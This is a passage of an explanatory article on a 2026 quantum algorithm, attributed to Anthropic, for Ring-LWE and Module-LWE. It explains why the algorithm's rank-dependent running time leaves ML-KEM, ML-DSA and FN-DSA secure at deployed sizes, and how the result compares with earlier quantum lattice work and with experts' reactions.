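The simplified bound, $n^{O(\log n)}$, makes the algorithm look faster than the full bound does. When the rank k is fixed, poly(k) is a constant, so the O notation hides it. If poly(k) were k⁵, for example, a rank of 3 would multiply the exponent by 243, and the simplified bound would not show this.

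CIRG also omits polynomial factors in the input length, the number of bits needed to write the problem down. A 3-by-3 array of polynomials with 256 coefficients each, modulo 3,329, takes 27,648 bits. If an omitted factor were the square of this length, it would multiply the running time by about 760 million. Such factors have little effect on the overall growth when n is very large, but they can matter a lot at n = 256.

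We can see how the function grows if we set poly(k) and every hidden constant to 1, which leaves $n^{\log n}$. Since $n = 2^{\log n}$, this equals $2^{(\log n)^2}$. The table compares the exponent $(\log n)^2$ with $n$, the exponent in the simple exponential $2^n$.

| Degree n | log n | Exponent of 2 in $n^{\log n}$ | Exponent of 2 in $2^n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8 | 64 | 256 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
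| 65,536 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 400 | 1,048,576 |

These numbers show how the running time grows, but they are not estimates of the actual number of steps. The first row does not mean that the attack takes $2^{64}$ steps against a standard of degree 256. CIRG's estimate for even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA is far higher.

The table does show that a larger degree adds little protection. Doubling the exponent squares the number of steps an attacker needs. Against an attack that takes $2^n$ steps, a designer can achieve this by doubling n. Against one that takes $n^{\log n}$ steps, raising the exponent from 64 to 128 requires increasing the degree from 256 to about 2,500, roughly ten times larger. Doubling the exponent again, to 256, requires a degree of 65,536, about 26 times larger still. Keys and messages would grow with the degree and soon be too large to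 use.

Justin Thaler, a research partner at Andreessen Horowitz and a member of CIRG, makes the same point less technically in EconoTimes' *Anthropic quantum attack leaves Jolt security estimate unchanged* (2026). He says that increasing one of the problems' dimensions (the degree) protects less against a quantum attacker than people had expected.

However, the hidden constants determine where the advantage begins. With a constant of 1 in the exponent, $n^{\log n}$ is smaller than $2^n$ for every n above 16. If the constant were 10, it would become smaller only just before n = 1,024. If it were 1,000, this would not happen until n was somewhere between 262,144 and 524,288. (These constants are invented, and real attacks on lattices don't take exactly $2^n$ steps.)

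### Why the rank matters

The exponent also depends on the rank, as Aaronson stressed in the update that Tsai quotes. Before publication, Aaronson had described the running time as $n^{\mathrm{polylog}(n)}$, meaning n raised to some fixed power of log n, without mentioning the rank.

The two descriptions agree as long as the rank is small. If k grows as log n and poly(k) is k², the running time is $n^{(\log n)^3}$, which is still quasi-polynomial in the broad sense. At n = 1,048,576, the exponent of 2 would be 160,000, which is much larger than 400 but still well below the simple exponential's 1,048,576. This is presumably why the draft's title included "small rank". If k grew in proportion to n, or even to its square root, the running time would no longer be quasi-polynomial.

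The next table holds the degree n fixed at 256, so (log n)² is 64 and the exponent of 2 is 64 times poly(k). It covers three possible polynomials, with all other constants again set to 1. The last column is for an attack that ignores the structure and whose running time is 2 to the power of 256k, the total number of coefficients.

| Rank k | If poly(k) = k | If poly(k) = k² | If poly(k) = k³ | Ignoring the structure |
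|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 256 |
| 2 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 512 |
| 3 | 192 | 576 | 1,728 | 768 |
| 4 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 1,024 |

(As before, these are made-up cases that show how the formula behaves, not estimates of any attack.)

The structured attack keeps its advantage at every rank if poly(k) is k, but loses it by rank 4 if poly(k) is k², and by rank 2 if poly(k) is k³. In the k³ case, each increase beyond rank 2 slows the structured attack more than the simple one. The threat to ML-KEM, whose three versions have ranks of 2, 3 and 4, and to ML-DSA therefore depends heavily on the polynomial. This is why Aaronson is cautious about the effect on encryption.

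A lattice of a given total size can thus be much easier or harder to attack, depending on how its designer divides it into polynomials. In this simplified picture, a lattice with 1,048,576 coefficients has an exponent of 400 if it uses a single polynomial of that degree. If it uses 1,024 polynomials of degree 1,024, the exponent is 102,400 when poly(k) is k and about 105 million when poly(k) is k². The last figure is a hundred times the exponent for attacking the whole lattice without using its structure.

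The difference between degree and rank is consistent with the source of the speed-up, which CIRG attributes to the kind of algebraic structure that the standards use. That structure is within the polynomials. Multiplying a polynomial by x only shifts its coefficients and changes the sign of one, so the length of the vector stays the same. A short vector in a module lattice of degree n therefore comes with at least n − 1 others of the same length. Cryptographers have long known this, but it had sped up attacks by only a small polynomial factor. The new algorithm gains far more from the structure, and the gain increases with the degree because longer polynomials have more of this structure.

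Raising the rank adds more polynomials without making any of them longer. In the extreme case, each polynomial has degree 1 and is just a number, and the module lattice is an ordinary unstructured lattice with k dimensions. The formula is no longer useful even near this extreme, because at degree 2, log n is 1 and the running time is 2 raised to the power poly(k), which is exponential in the rank or worse. Older attacks on unstructured lattices are also exponential, so this part of the theorem is consistent with Anthropic not having found a better quantum attack on systems that use those lattices.

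## Does the algorithm threaten ML-KEM and ML-DSA?

The algorithm does not threaten ML-KEM or ML-DSA at the sizes in use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) found that older attacks would break either standard with vastly less computation, and no one is close to being able to run even those. But both standards rely on the kinds of problem that the algorithm solves, so their security depends on how much computation the algorithm needs at those sizes.

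### What the standards do

ML-KEM is a key-encapsulation mechanism, which lets two parties set up a shared secret over a connection that others can read. In NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024), the parties are Alice and Bob. Alice generates a public key and a private key, and sends Bob the public one. Bob uses it to produce a 256-bit secret and a ciphertext, and sends back only the ciphertext. Alice uses her private key to recover the secret from the ciphertext. They can then encrypt their messages with a fast conventional cipher such as AES, which needs both sides to hold the same key.

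Ryan mentions browsers, messaging apps and OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, as software that supports ML-KEM. NIST approves all three versions of ML-KEM for sensitive but unclassified US government communications and recommends the middle one, ML-KEM-768, as the default.

ML-DSA produces digital signatures. The signer signs a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from the signer and hasn't changed since. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) lists email, funds transfers and software distribution among the uses. In *FIPS 204 Status Update*, Perlner (2024) expected ML-DSA to become the main signature scheme that NIST approves for general use. Ryan reports that some systems already use it to sign software and certificates.

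An attacker who broke ML-KEM could read traffic recorded years earlier. Breaking ML-DSA would let an attacker sign a malicious software update that computers would accept as genuine, but it would not expose old messages.

### What an attacker would have to solve

An ML-KEM public key is a list of noisy equations, like the four equations modulo 17 in the example of Regev's scheme. To make an ML-KEM-768 key, Alice's computer picks three secret polynomials, each with 256 small coefficients. It also generates a three-by-three array of random polynomials modulo 3,329 and three error polynomials with small coefficients. Each row of the array then gives one equation:

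$$t_i = a_{i1}s_1 + a_{i2}s_2 + a_{i3}s_3 + e_i$$

Alice publishes the array and the three answers, $t_1$ to $t_3$, as her public key and keeps the secret polynomials as her private key. Working out the private key from the public key is therefore a Module-LWE problem of degree 256 and rank 3.

Alice's public key contains a random 32-byte seed, from which Bob's computer can regenerate the array, so she doesn't have to send its 2,304 numbers. The three answers take up another 1,152 bytes, which brings the public key to 1,184 bytes.

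Written out coefficient by coefficient, the public key amounts to 768 equations in 768 unknowns. These almost certainly determine the private key, even though two noisy equations in two unknowns had a convincing wrong solution in the earlier example. Any secret would fit Alice's equations if the errors could be any size, but the errors and the true secret's coefficients all lie between −2 and 2. There are $5^{768}$ possible secrets with coefficients this small. A wrong one leaves errors that are roughly random modulo 3,329, so the chance that all 768 of them lie between −2 and 2 is about $(5/3329)^{768}$. The expected number of wrong secrets that fit is the product of these two numbers, $(25/3329)^{768}$, which is less than $10^{-1600}$. An attacker's only obstacle is therefore the amount of computation needed to find the private key.

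Bob's ciphertext also consists of noisy equations, with a new secret that his computer picks for each ciphertext. To send 256 random bits, the computer adds 0 or 1,665 (about half of 3,329) to each coefficient of one answer, much as in Regev's scheme. An eavesdropper can attack either the public key or a single ciphertext, and both are Module-LWE problems. Breaking the public key would expose everything that anyone encrypts with it.

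An ML-DSA public key has a similar form, with a modulus of 8,380,417, so finding the private key is again a Module-LWE problem. But a forger may not need the private key. An ML-DSA signature includes a list of polynomials that must satisfy an equation made from the public key and the message, and their coefficients must stay below a limit. Without the limit, anyone could find a solution by ordinary elimination. Finding a solution within the limit without the private key is closely related to Module-SIS, which is why PQ Crypto Registry's *ML-DSA* lists both Module-SIS and Module-LWE among the scheme's assumptions.

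Anthropic's algorithm applies to some versions of Module-LWE and, by Andreessen Horowitz's account, Module-SIS. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026), *Politico* reported that Anthropic called the findings theoretical because its models could solve only some of the equations needed to break the standards. This may be a garbled account of the fact that the algorithm applies to some versions of the lattice problems. CIRG describes an attack that can be applied to the standards but needs an absurd amount of computation, not one that solves part of an ML-KEM key and then gets stuck.

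### Why growth in the degree doesn't reach the standards

Each standard has three versions. The number in an ML-KEM version's name is the total number of secret coefficients, so ML-KEM-512 has two secret polynomials of 256 coefficients each. The two digits in an ML-DSA version's name are the dimensions of the array. ML-DSA-65, for example, has six equations in five secret polynomials.

| Version | Degree n | Rank k (secret polynomials) | Equations in the public key | Modulus |
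|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 256 | 2 | 2 | 3,329 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 256 | 3 | 3 | 3,329 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 256 | 4 | 4 | 3,329 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 256 | 4 | 4 | 8,380,417 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 256 | 5 | 6 | 8,380,417 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 256 | 7 | 8 | 8,380,417 |

The degree is the same in every row. CIRG points out that the new algorithm's speed-up applies as the degree grows, whereas ML-KEM and ML-DSA increase the rank to reach higher security levels.

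Another family of schemes could keep the rank at 2 and use degrees of 256, 512, 1,024 and so on. Its first member would be the same size as ML-KEM-512. As the degree increased, the new algorithm would eventually become faster than the older attacks, and after that each doubling would add much less security against a quantum computer than the schemes' designers had expected. This is the kind of scaling that CIRG refers to. Moving from ML-KEM-512 to ML-KEM-1024 instead keeps the degree at 256 and doubles the rank, which makes the new algorithm much slower because the rank appears in the exponent of its running time.

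A different algorithm with the same kind of growth might be fast at a degree of 256, so that degree does not guarantee safety by itself. CIRG therefore had to estimate the computation separately for the sizes in use.

The rank that an attacker faces can also be higher than the rank in the table. A common way to attack Module-LWE is to build a lattice that contains the secret and error polynomials together as one unusually short vector. ML-KEM-512 has two of each, so this lattice has a rank of about 4 and about 1,024 dimensions. In an evaluation of ML-KEM for CRYPTREC, the Japanese government's cryptography project, Espitau, Katsumata and colleagues (2026) put the ranks of the lattices behind ML-KEM public keys between 4 and 9. Any attack whose running time rises steeply with the rank takes much longer if it has to work on these higher-rank lattices.

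Espitau and colleagues also reviewed the attacks that use algebraic structure and concluded in March 2026 that none did better against ML-KEM than attacks that ignore the structure, either at its actual sizes or asymptotically. Anthropic's result now gives an attack that uses the structure an asymptotic advantage if the degree is allowed to grow. It does not change Espitau and colleagues' figures for ML-KEM as it stands.

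### How far apart the attacks are

The older attacks use lattice reduction methods more powerful than the LLL algorithm. LLL improves a basis by working on pairs of neighbouring vectors, while these methods find the shortest vector in larger blocks. Larger blocks give a better basis, but the time needed grows exponentially with block size. With the fastest known method, one search in a block of β dimensions takes roughly $2^{0.292\beta}$ steps. Attacking ML-KEM-512 requires blocks of about 400 dimensions.

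Espitau and colleagues estimated the computation needed to attack each version of ML-KEM in two ways. The conservative figures deliberately understate the attacker's work, since they include a single search in the largest block and almost nothing else. The refined figures include more of the work. Both columns below are for the best attack, which guesses part of the secret and then uses lattice vectors to test the guesses.

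| Version | Conservative estimate | Refined estimate | NIST's target | Anthropic's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | $2^{115}$ | $2^{139.7}$ | $2^{143}$ | far more than $2^{1000}$ |
| ML-KEM-768 | $2^{174}$ | $2^{196.4}$ | $2^{207}$ | no separate figure |
| ML-KEM-1024 | $2^{242}$ | $2^{262.3}$ | $2^{272}$ | no separate figure |

NIST's targets are the amounts of computation needed to break AES by trying every key, for keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. The refined estimates fall slightly short of these targets, but Espitau and colleagues treat the estimates as lower bounds. For ML-KEM-512, they name two omitted factors that would add about 2.5 and 5 to the exponent, enough to bring it above the target of 143. The estimates also leave out the resources needed to store and read an enormous amount of data, which may be the largest requirement in practice.

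Even $2^{140}$ steps are too many to carry out. A million supercomputers, each performing $10^{18}$ steps per second, would need about 44 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe.

The last column comes from a footnote in CIRG's statement. CIRG writes there that, on assumptions that favour the attacker, "even (say)" $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far fewer than the attack needs against ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards. So $2^{1000}$ is a round lower bound, not CIRG's estimate of how many operations the attack needs. Otto correctly describes $2^{1000}$ as a 302-digit number of operations.

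The older attack on ML-KEM-512 needs about $2^{140}$ operations, so $2^{1000}$ is larger by a factor of $2^{860}$, or about $10^{259}$. The gap in resources is wider still, because the older attack runs on ordinary computers and CIRG expects a quantum computation to take far more resources than an ordinary one of similar length.

CIRG used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate the resources it would need, so the figure presumably already accounts for some improvements on the version in Anthropic's paper. The statement doesn't include the calculation, so readers can't check the figure directly.

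Estimates of lattice attacks have been wrong before. In 2022 MATZOV, the Israeli military's encryption centre, reported an improved attack that seemed to push the scheme behind ML-KEM below NIST's security targets. According to Espitau and colleagues, later researchers showed that the analysis assumed a kind of statistical independence that fails in the cases MATZOV relied on. That dispute was about whether ML-KEM fell slightly short of its targets, whereas the new algorithm's exponent would have to fall from over 1,000 to about 140 to match the older attacks on ML-KEM-512. CIRG's estimate could therefore be badly wrong without changing the conclusion about the current version of the attack.

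Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told the US broadcaster NPR that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers "larger than the Earth or more", according to Inquisitr. Inquisitr also reports, without naming a source, that a computer able to run the attack would need many more atoms than the observable universe contains.

These remarks concern the size of the machine, while CIRG's figure is a number of operations. A smaller computer could perform more operations by running for longer, but not nearly enough. Even if each of the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe had performed a million billion operations per second since the Big Bang, the total would be less than $10^{113}$, whereas $2^{1000}$ is about $10^{301}$. If anything, Vaikuntanathan's comparison makes the attack sound more feasible than it is.

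Anthropic said that it had tested whether the method could endanger widely deployed security schemes, and that the method could not. In the announcement that Inquisitr quotes, it added that the papers make no practical difference to the security of systems in use today. Ryan notes that in the attack paper, Anthropic makes the same point about the versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA in use.

This agrees with CIRG's estimate, but it is weaker evidence about what others might manage later. Otto writes that Anthropic concluded the method "could not become a real-world threat", which is more than an unsuccessful test can establish. Anthropic's failure to extend the method suggests there was no easy extension for its models to find, though the company has not said publicly how hard it tried.

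### FN-DSA

In August 2024, NIST announced that it intended to base a third lattice-based standard, now called FN-DSA, on the signature scheme Falcon (Federal Register, 2024). Falcon's keys and signatures are smaller than those of ML-DSA, but Perlner notes that it needs floating-point arithmetic, which ML-DSA avoids.

FN-DSA relies on NTRU rather than Module-LWE, but it uses the same kind of ring as ML-KEM and ML-DSA, with a degree of 512 or 1,024. It is the only one of the three schemes whose stronger version raises the degree rather than the rank, and the new algorithm does comparatively well as the degree increases. If the algorithm also works on NTRU, CIRG's warning about scaling up applies more directly to FN-DSA than to ML-KEM or ML-DSA.

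Ryan considers degrees of 256, 512 and 1,024 much smaller than the "extremely large degrees" that the attack requires, and concludes that the result does not break FN-DSA either. But Ryan also thinks that the strength of all three schemes needs reassessing. Less of that work has been done for FN-DSA, because CIRG's figure of $2^{1000}$ covers only ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44.

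## Why is it an advance in quantum algorithms for lattice problems?

The theorem behind the new algorithm goes well beyond what anyone had proved about quantum computers and lattices. Before November 2026, the fast quantum algorithms for structured lattices worked only on ideal lattices, which have rank one, and found vectors far too long to break encryption. The new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time at any fixed rank and solves some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. The attack based on it needs more than $2^{1000}$ operations, so it will not decrypt anything.

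### Units and hidden cycles

The first step came from number theory. Eisenträger, Hallgren and colleagues (2014) showed in *A quantum algorithm for computing the unit group* that a quantum computer can find the units of a ring in polynomial time, even when the degree is large. A unit is an element whose inverse is also in the ring. The only units among the whole numbers are 1 and −1, but polynomial rings have many more. In the ring with x⁴ = −1, for example, 1 + x − x³ is a unit because multiplying it by −1 + x − x³ gives 1. All its powers are units too.

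The simplest version of the problem is Pell's equation, a² − db² = 1, where d is given and a and b are unknown whole numbers. For d = 3, the smallest positive solution is a = 2 and b = 1, and the next is a = 7 and b = 4. All the positive solutions come from powers of a single unit, 2 + √3, whose square is 7 + 4√3. But the smallest solution can be enormous even when d is small. For d = 61, it is a = 1,766,319,049 and b = 226,153,980. For larger d, just writing the solution down can take exponentially long.

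Shor's method applies because the units produce a hidden cycle. If we plot each number a + b√3 as the point (a + b√3, a − b√3), the points form a lattice in the plane. Multiplying every number by 2 + √3 stretches this lattice by a factor of about 3.73 in one direction and squeezes it by the same factor in the other, and the result is the original lattice. So if we keep stretching and squeezing at a steady rate, the lattice returns to its starting position at regular intervals, and we can work out the unit from the length of the interval.

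Hallgren had already used this cycle in a quantum algorithm for Pell's equation, and later work extended the method to rings of any fixed degree. High degrees were harder because one lattice has many bases, and the computer has to recognize when two bases describe the same lattice. The earlier way of doing this seemed to require finding shortest vectors, which takes time exponential in the degree. Eisenträger and colleagues avoided this by preparing a quantum superposition of the lattice's points, with the most weight on points near the origin. This superposition depends on the lattice but hardly at all on the basis used to prepare it.

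This algorithm finds units, not short vectors. Eisenträger and colleagues wrote that it was still an open question whether high-degree ideal lattices are secure against quantum computers, though they thought their result might help answer it.

### From units to short vectors

It did help, within two years. The simplest ideal lattices consist of all the multiples of one polynomial, called a generator. Multiplying the generator by a unit gives another generator of the same lattice, often a much longer one. In the ring with x⁴ = −1, we can start with 2 + x and multiply repeatedly by the unit 1 + x − x³:

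| Times multiplied | Generator | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 + x | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3 + 3x + x² − 2x³ | 4.8 |
| 2 | 8 + 7x + 2x² − 4x³ | 11.5 |

Someone who has only the last generator can recover the first by dividing by the unit twice. A ring of degree n has n/2 − 1 independent units, so at high degree the hard part is working out how many times to divide by each. This is another lattice problem, but the known explicit units of the power-of-two cyclotomic rings make it easy.

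In 2016 Biasse and Song published a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for finding some generator of an ideal lattice that has a single generator, and Cramer, Ducas, Peikert and Regev showed how to shorten it. Together, these results were enough to break schemes whose private key was an unusually short generator. As *Reductions from Module Lattices to Free Module Lattices* (De Micheli, Micciancio and colleagues, 2023) explains, only a tiny fraction of ideal lattices have a single generator, but work in 2017 extended the method to the rest.

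These algorithms run in polynomial time, but the vectors they find can be about $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ times as long as the shortest one, where n is the degree, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. At a degree of 1,048,576, that factor is $2^{1024}$. An attack on encryption typically needs a factor that is a modest power of n, such as n², which is only $2^{40}$ at this degree. Dividing by more units does not reduce the factor enough, because even the shortest generator is usually far longer than the shortest vector in the lattice.

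The result was still a speed-up, because the best known methods for general lattices need roughly $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps to find vectors of this quality. It also made cryptographers more suspicious of ideal lattices. Peikert and Regev, two of the three inventors of Ring-LWE, helped discover the result.

### Why rank two was harder

Ring-LWE uses single polynomials, but an attacker has to deal with two kinds of unknown polynomial, the secret and the errors. De Micheli and colleagues describe how a Ring-LWE problem becomes a search for a nearby point in a lattice of rank two. Ideal lattices have rank one, so a fast algorithm for them would undermine the security proof for Ring-LWE without giving anyone a way to break Ring-LWE itself.

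Moving from rank one to rank two causes at least two problems. One is that changes of basis become much more complicated, because their order starts to matter. At rank one, dividing a generator by two units in turn gives the same result in either order. At rank two, suppose the basis consists of vectors a and b. Adding the first vector to the second and then the second to the first gives 2a + b and a + b. Reversing the steps gives a + b and a + 2b. Quantum computers are good at finding hidden cycles when the order of the steps makes no difference, as in Shor's algorithms and the unit algorithm. Nobody has found an equally general method for cases where the order matters.

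The other obstacle is division. In the example with arrows on graph paper, repeated subtraction shortened (12, 11) and (7, 7) until it reached the shortest vector. The method works because dividing one whole number by another leaves a remainder smaller than the divisor. With polynomials, the quotient usually has fractional coefficients. Rounding each to the nearest whole number leaves an error of up to ½, and these errors combine. At degree 256, the remainder is typically about 4.6 times as long as the divisor, so subtraction no longer shortens the vectors.

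Lee and colleagues found a partial way round this in 2019. They adapted the LLL algorithm to module lattices and showed that anyone who could find short vectors at rank two could efficiently find them at higher ranks. For rank two itself, their algorithm replaces ordinary division with a closest vector problem, the task of finding the lattice point nearest to a given target. The lattice in that problem depends only on the ring, so it is the same for every key. However, the algorithm takes solutions to the closest vector problem as given, and no one had a fast way to find them. It also needed a quantum computer, and its analysis depended on unproven assumptions. De Micheli and colleagues later removed the need for a quantum computer, but the closest vector problem remained.

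By 2023, specialists had fast quantum methods for rank one that found poor vectors, and a method for higher ranks that was missing a component. Because rank one had not been solved well, a theorem that gives a quasi-polynomial running time at any fixed rank is a much bigger step than it would otherwise be.

### Yilei Chen's claim

*Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) claimed a far better result, which seemed to hold for eight or nine days in April 2024. It described a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for plain LWE, which has no algebraic structure. Through Regev's reduction, the algorithm would also have found approximately short vectors in every n-dimensional lattice, within a factor of about $n^{4.5}$. No quantum algorithm known at the time did this for any fixed power of n, even in subexponential time.

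The algorithm had a nine-step quantum routine, and each run was supposed to produce one exact linear equation involving the secret and the errors. After enough runs, an ordinary computer could solve the equations by elimination, as in the error-free version of the two-unknown example.

The paper did not claim to break Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM. Chen explained that when the errors stay small, the algorithm needs a modulus of at least about n², where n is the number of unknowns. For 768 unknowns, that is roughly 590,000, while Kyber's modulus is 3,329. Still, a polynomial-time algorithm that came so close to breaking the schemes in use would have left little reason to trust them for long.

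Prominent cryptographers took the claim seriously. Matthew Green called it a "bombshell" in *A quick post on Chen’s algorithm* (2024), and Nigel Smart tried to work out the consequences for LWE-based systems in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*. Both warned readers that they were not experts on the quantum side. Few people knew enough about both lattices and quantum algorithms to check the proof.

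Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the ninth step of Chen's algorithm. By 19 April, Chen had announced the error and did not know how to fix it. The ninth step was meant to extract the linear equation, and without it the earlier steps did not lead to a solution of LWE.

Specialists disagreed about what the paper meant. In his Communications of the ACM essay *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024), Bruce Schneier reports that Craig Gentry, who invented the first fully homomorphic encryption schemes, thought an attack that doesn't work changes nothing. Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, saw the paper as a sign of how much people still had to learn about quantum attacks on lattices. Schneier agreed with Shamir. He argued that the lack of a quantum attack was weaker evidence of security than it seemed, because researchers had spent decades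 trying to break lattice systems with ordinary computers and much less time trying with quantum ones. He also pointed out that lattices are full of hidden periodic patterns, the kind Shor's algorithm exploits, and predicted more results.

Gentry was right about the security of LWE in April 2024, since a broken proof is not evidence of an attack. But Shamir and Schneier were commenting on how thoroughly people had searched, and Anthropic's result supports their point because an AI model found something the specialists had missed.

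The episode also gave people a reason to be wary of the next such claim. When Chen's paper appeared, Schneier's *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024) quoted a reader's comment that earlier quantum algorithms for lattice problems had turned out to be wrong or to work only in simple special cases. Anthropic's algorithm avoids the first problem because Lean has checked every step of the proof, and a gap like the one in Chen's ninth step would have made the check fail. The algorithm does cover only a special case, module lattices over power-of-two cyclotomic rings, but NIST chose that case for its standards.

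### Other results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have also tried to solve lattice problems through the dihedral coset problem. A quantum computer is given many quantum states, each a superposition of two numbers. The difference between the two numbers is the same in every state, and the computer has to find it. The problem is named after the dihedral group, which consists of the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon, where the order of the operations matters. Regev showed in 2002 that a good enough algorithm for the dihedral coset problem would find short vectors in lattices.

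Kuperberg's algorithm solves the dihedral coset problem in roughly $2^{\sqrt{\log N}}$ steps, where $N$ is the modulus. This is subexponential in the bit length of $N$. But for a lattice of dimension $n$, Regev's reduction produces an $N$ of about $2^{n^2}$. Its logarithm is about $n^2$, and the square root of that is $n$, so the running time is exponential in $n$ and the quantum approach gains nothing over ordinary attacks.

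Bai, Jangir and colleagues (2025), in *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem*, solved a variant of the dihedral coset problem in which each state combines many multiples of the secret instead of two numbers. Their algorithm's running time is probably the nearest published precedent for that of Anthropic's. However, it did not lead to a fast algorithm for LWE, because it needs a quasi-polynomial number of states and the known reductions from LWE supply only a polynomial number. It also requires a modulus that is a power of two, while ML-KEM's modulus, 3,329, is prime.

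In August 2026 Daniel Simon, whose work in the 1990s inspired Shor's algorithm, posted a draft that claimed a polynomial-time solution to the original dihedral coset problem. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry responded with a theorem that rules out the approach as they understood it, and said they knew of no repair that would meaningfully avoid the theorem. Simon posted a revised version in October. Chen's paper on quantum algorithms for lattices had also quickly met a serious objection.

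Algorithms for ordinary computers also made some progress in 2026. In *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE*, Xuyuan Han, Yiming Gao and Hu (2026) proved that an algorithm can distinguish plain LWE equations from random ones using $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$ time and memory, where Θ means "up to constant factors". The proof covers prime moduli that grow as a fixed power of n greater than ½, if the errors grow more slowly than any power of n. It also covers errors that grow as a power of n if the modulus is quasi-polynomial. The improvement over exponential time is slight, since ln ln n is about 1.9 at n = 768 and only 2.6 at n = 1,048,576. The proof doesn't directly apply to ML-KEM, because it assumes equations without module structure. Separately from Anthropic's result, the slightly subexponential attacks that build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis do apply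 to structured lattices.

The table sets the new algorithm beside the earlier results that stand.

| Result | Problem | Running time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenträger and colleagues, 2014 | Units of a ring | Polynomial (quantum) | Does not find short vectors |
| Work of 2016–2017 | Short vectors in ideal lattices | Polynomial (quantum) | Rank one; vectors up to about $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ times too long |
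| Lee and colleagues, 2019 | Short vectors in module lattices | Polynomial, given a closest-vector solver | No fast solver |
| Bai and colleagues, 2025 | Extrapolated dihedral coset problem | Quasi-polynomial (quantum) | Needs more states than LWE supplies |
| Han, Gao and Hu, 2026 | Plain LWE | $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$ (classical) | Barely faster than exponential |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE | $n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\cdot\log n}$ (quantum) | Very slow as the rank k grows |

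### What specialists make of it

Hours before the paper came out, Scott Aaronson wrote that the algorithm "*must* represent a significant advance in quantum algorithms in general". Aaronson did not yet know how it worked and inferred this from the title and the reported running time. The inference is natural, because the standard quantum techniques had failed on these problems for decades. Chen lists several of them, including period finding, quantum walks and Kuperberg's method, and notes that none seemed to give a large speed-up for finding short vectors in general lattices.

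A new quantum algorithm does not always contain a new quantum technique. The 2016 work on ideal lattices used existing quantum methods for units and generators, and its new part was a classical argument about how to shorten a generator. Anthropic's algorithm could likewise owe most of its speed to a discovery about rings, in which case it would be a major advance on lattice problems but might not help much with anything else. Nothing in the assessment by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) suggests the broader result that the first commenter under Aaronson's post hoped for, a solution to the general problem of finding hidden patterns when the order of the steps matters, which might also lead to a solution to graph isomorphism, another old problem. Most other problems lack the algebraic structure that the speed-up exploits.

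In an update written after the papers came out and quoted by Tsai, Aaronson says more precisely that for a fixed rank the running time grows much more slowly with the degree than anyone had known or expected, and more slowly than anyone knows how to achieve with an ordinary computer. The comparison with ordinary computers matters to theorists like Aaronson because large quantum speed-ups are rare. Eisenträger and colleagues observed in 2014 that most of the exponential ones came from number theory, and the list has not grown much since. The new speed-up is over the best known classical algorithms, and no one has proved that an ordinary computer couldn't do as well. The classical attacks of 2026 show that those algorithms are still improving.

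The dependence on rank makes the advance narrower than Aaronson first thought. The theorem is still striking because it shows that some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE are no longer hard for quantum computers when the degree is large and the rank is small, but little has changed for high-rank module lattices.

Aaronson recommended Chris Peikert's commentary on the paper as "very helpful". Peikert, who worked on both Ring-LWE and the 2016 algorithm for ideal lattices, is unusually well placed to judge the result. CIRG, to which Peikert belongs, claims only an asymptotic advance in its statement.

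According to Keegan Ryan, the new result is that, at extremely large degrees, a structured lattice is easier to break than an unstructured one of similar size. Ryan sees this as a new line of attack for researchers to explore.

Other cryptographers were enthusiastic but gave fewer reasons. Nadim Kobeissi called the result "deeply remarkable" in a post that Constantin quotes, though he seems to have been at least as impressed by Claude's part in it. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, an essay for a general audience, Ben-Sasson (2026) calls the result a breakthrough that people shouldn't dismiss, even though it poses no immediate threat. The theorem's running time at rank two and above is much better evidence than these reactions of how far the result goes beyond earlier work.

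## How did the papers change confidence in structured and unstructured lattices?

According to 每日天使, Anthropic said on X that the quantum algorithm had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers had raised its confidence in unstructured ones. Anthropic also said that it still counts ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which use structured lattices, among the strongest public-key algorithms. They can keep that place despite worse long-term prospects because breaking RSA or elliptic curves would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack needs.

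The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) also became more confident in unstructured lattices. It cited the theorems in the other papers and Anthropic's failure to find better attacks, and called the findings "meaningful evidence" that mainstream unstructured systems can resist quantum computers.

### What the other three papers prove

Regev's theorem had already shown that an efficient LWE solver, together with a quantum computer, would solve GapSVP and SIVP on every lattice. But neither is quite the problem people mean when they say that short vectors are hard to find.

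A solution to SIVP doesn't always yield the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice. For example, in the lattice of points whose first coordinate is any whole number and whose second is a multiple of 1,000, the shortest nonzero vector is (1, 0), which has length 1. A solution to SIVP in this lattice consists of two vectors in independent directions, and at least one of them must have length 1,000 or more. If γ is 2, both can be up to 2,000 long, so (300, 1000) and (700, 1000) are a valid solution. The shortest nonzero vector you can make by adding whole-number multiples of these two is (400, 0), which is 400 times as long as (1, 0).

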